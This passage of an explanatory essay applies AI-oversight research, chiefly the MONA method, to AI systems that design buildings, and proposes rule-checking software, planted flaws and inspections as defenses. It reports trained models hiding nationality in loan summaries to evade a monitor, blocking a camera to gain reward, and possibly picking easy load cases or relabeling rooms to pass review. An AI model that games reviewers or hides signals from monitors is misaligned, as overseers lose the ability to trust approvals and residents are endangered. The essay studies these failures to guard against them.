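In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

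The last setting was a simple grid where a system earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. Ordinary training produced a system that blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in, while the MONA system pushed in one box.

Building design is closely parallel to the programming case. Suppose the designer first chooses which loads and construction stages to analyse, then draws joints that pass the analysis. Ordinary training on approvals could teach it to choose easy cases, even if it knows nothing about people. With MONA, an engineer would score the list of cases before seeing any joints, and a later permit would not raise that score. The engineer should check that the list covers the joints and the stages of construction, since the Miami bridge's reviewers analysed neither.

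The engineer's score must not depend on how things turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the loan model later decided, the hidden signals returned. A firm that scored a list of load cases by how often similar lists had led to permits would probably have the same problem. The designer will also perform less well, because it will not learn good strategies that the engineer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought ordinary monitoring could handle.

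MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step. A drawing with a weak joint in the wrong place still earns full approval if the engineer misses it, so the system still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is.

Decoupled approval and path-specific objectives therefore add less than they seem to for a designer that is already ignorant of people, because they remove the reward for manipulating the reviewer, which this designer mostly can't do. MONA adds more because it discourages choosing easy load cases, which the designer can do with engineering knowledge alone. None of the three helps when an attentive, honest reviewer is wrong about the drawing.

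### Rules that a machine can check

If software checks a design against the written rules before human review, some of the designer's mistakes never reach the reviewer. Singapore has gone further with this than most places. From 1 October 2026, new projects with a floor area of at least 5,000 square metres must use CORENET X, its online system for building approvals, according to *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures*, published by the country's Building and Construction Authority. Smaller projects are exempt because the costs might outweigh the benefits, so the rule could well exclude a small apartment building.

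Applicants submit a 3D digital model in which each part carries data about what it is. BCA's *Model Checker* explains that a tool of the same name tests the model against file standards, modelling standards and selected regulations. The tool's first release covers only some clauses from each agency's rules. Typical findings include low headroom and undersized bicycle parking. CORENET X's *Model Checker* says the project's own architects and engineers are responsible for confirming compliance. DailyCADCAM reports that a separate trial service checks door clearances and ramp gradients against Singapore's 2025 accessibility code, which would presumably have caught the short ramp in the Target store.

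BCA aims automated checking at requirements that its *technological enablers* calls "straightforward", such as the geometry of rooms and building parts. BCA's *new data requirements and technology* says connections and reinforcement details can stay in ordinary two-dimensional drawings. CORENET X's *Essential Points for Model Quality* lists steel connections and irregular foundations among the details that drawings may show instead. The Miami bridge failed at a connection, so some of the most dangerous flaws may be in the part of the submission that the machine reads least well.

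A rule check is especially useful for the apartment designer because it covers every window, including those in the courtyard. The firm can return the results to the designer thousands of times without teaching it anything about reviewers, provided that the software applies the written rule correctly and its programmers work from the building code rather than from reviewers' past decisions.

The pressure then falls on whatever the rules leave out. If the rule requires a 20-inch opening but does not say where the window must lead, a designer searching for efficient layouts might put the bedroom window on a sealed light shaft, where it loses little heat but provides no escape route. The same problem could arise with the joists if no rule mentions dampness behind insulation. The designer will find such gaps more often as the machine checks more designs.

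Room labels are another weak point, because a rule about bedroom windows applies only to rooms labeled as bedrooms. If the designer can choose the labels, its search may lead it to relabel a bedroom as a storeroom to remove the requirement, even if it has no idea what a bedroom is for. The applicant should therefore lock the labels before the search begins, and a person should check that they make sense.

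People would still decide whether an unusual wall is equivalent to a standard one, whether to waive a survey, and whether an escape route would work for someone who cannot use stairs. These decisions reveal more about the reviewers than measurements do, so it would be sensible to return the machine's results to the design AI without restriction, but either withhold the human verdicts or pass them through the engineer who rewrites comments.

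### Measuring what gets through

All these measures would be easier to judge if cities knew how often their reviewers miss a flaw. Ordinary records cannot show this, because a missed flaw looks the same as a sound design. Cities can measure it by planting flaws. An engineer adds a known flaw to a sound set of drawings and slips the file into the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer passes it, the city records a miss and cancels the approval before anyone can build from it.

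Because the city knows that each of these designs breaks the code, the share that passes is an estimate of the miss rate. But a precise overall estimate takes a lot of work. If reviewers miss 5 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 22%. With 50 misses out of 500, it narrows to about 8% to 13%. The AutoCodes reviewers took four or five hours to check exits alone, so even 50 files could take more than 200 hours.

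A blind spot for one type of flaw is much easier to find. If reviewers missed one flaw in ten regardless of type, three planted courtyard windows would all get through only 1 time in 1,000. A city that saw all three get through could start measuring courtyards right away.

The results list what reviewers overlook, so the designer should not learn from them. The city can share them with reviewers and inspectors, but it should tell the firm only about the rule. The method also tests only for errors that the people planting them have thought of. An engineer who has not considered moisture will not plant a damp joist, so the measured miss rate is probably too low for the flaws that matter most.

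Physical tests can find problems that nobody thought of. A laboratory could build a section of the insulated wall, keep one side warm and humid and the other cold for several months, then open it and look at the joists. Someone could try to climb through the window, and an elderly volunteer could pull the heavy door. The firm can give the designer the results as measurements of dampness, distance and force. The designer could learn something about human bodies from them, but not what reviewers overlook.

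A dampness reading is a safer reward than a permit because it is much closer to what the residents need. Using it need not conflict with MONA, which keeps outcomes out of the overseer's approval, because Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most useful where people can measure outcomes only imperfectly. The city should choose which walls go to the laboratory, since Arconic sold its panels with a certificate for a different product. Test conditions should also vary, or the designer may learn to make walls that last only as long as the test.

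Laboratories cannot run decades-long tests on whole buildings, so someone also has to inspect finished ones. Inspectors now mostly compare the work with the approved drawings, which is not enough. The city could also require moisture sensors at a random sample of joist ends and open some walls after two winters.

Random inspection works best against the flaws that training has spread most widely. Training on approvals can make a flaw common because reviewers never see it, but inspectors who look in the right place then need fewer checks to find it. If 5% of walls are damp, inspectors need to open about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding a damp one. If training has raised the share to 44%, they need to open only about five.

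The first inspection results would take two years to arrive, and by then a vendor with 5,000 projects a year would have 10,000 under way or finished. The city could limit an unfamiliar wall design to 60 buildings until inspectors had opened some of the walls. This would delay the vendor's wider sales by two years but leave far fewer homes to repair if the design failed.
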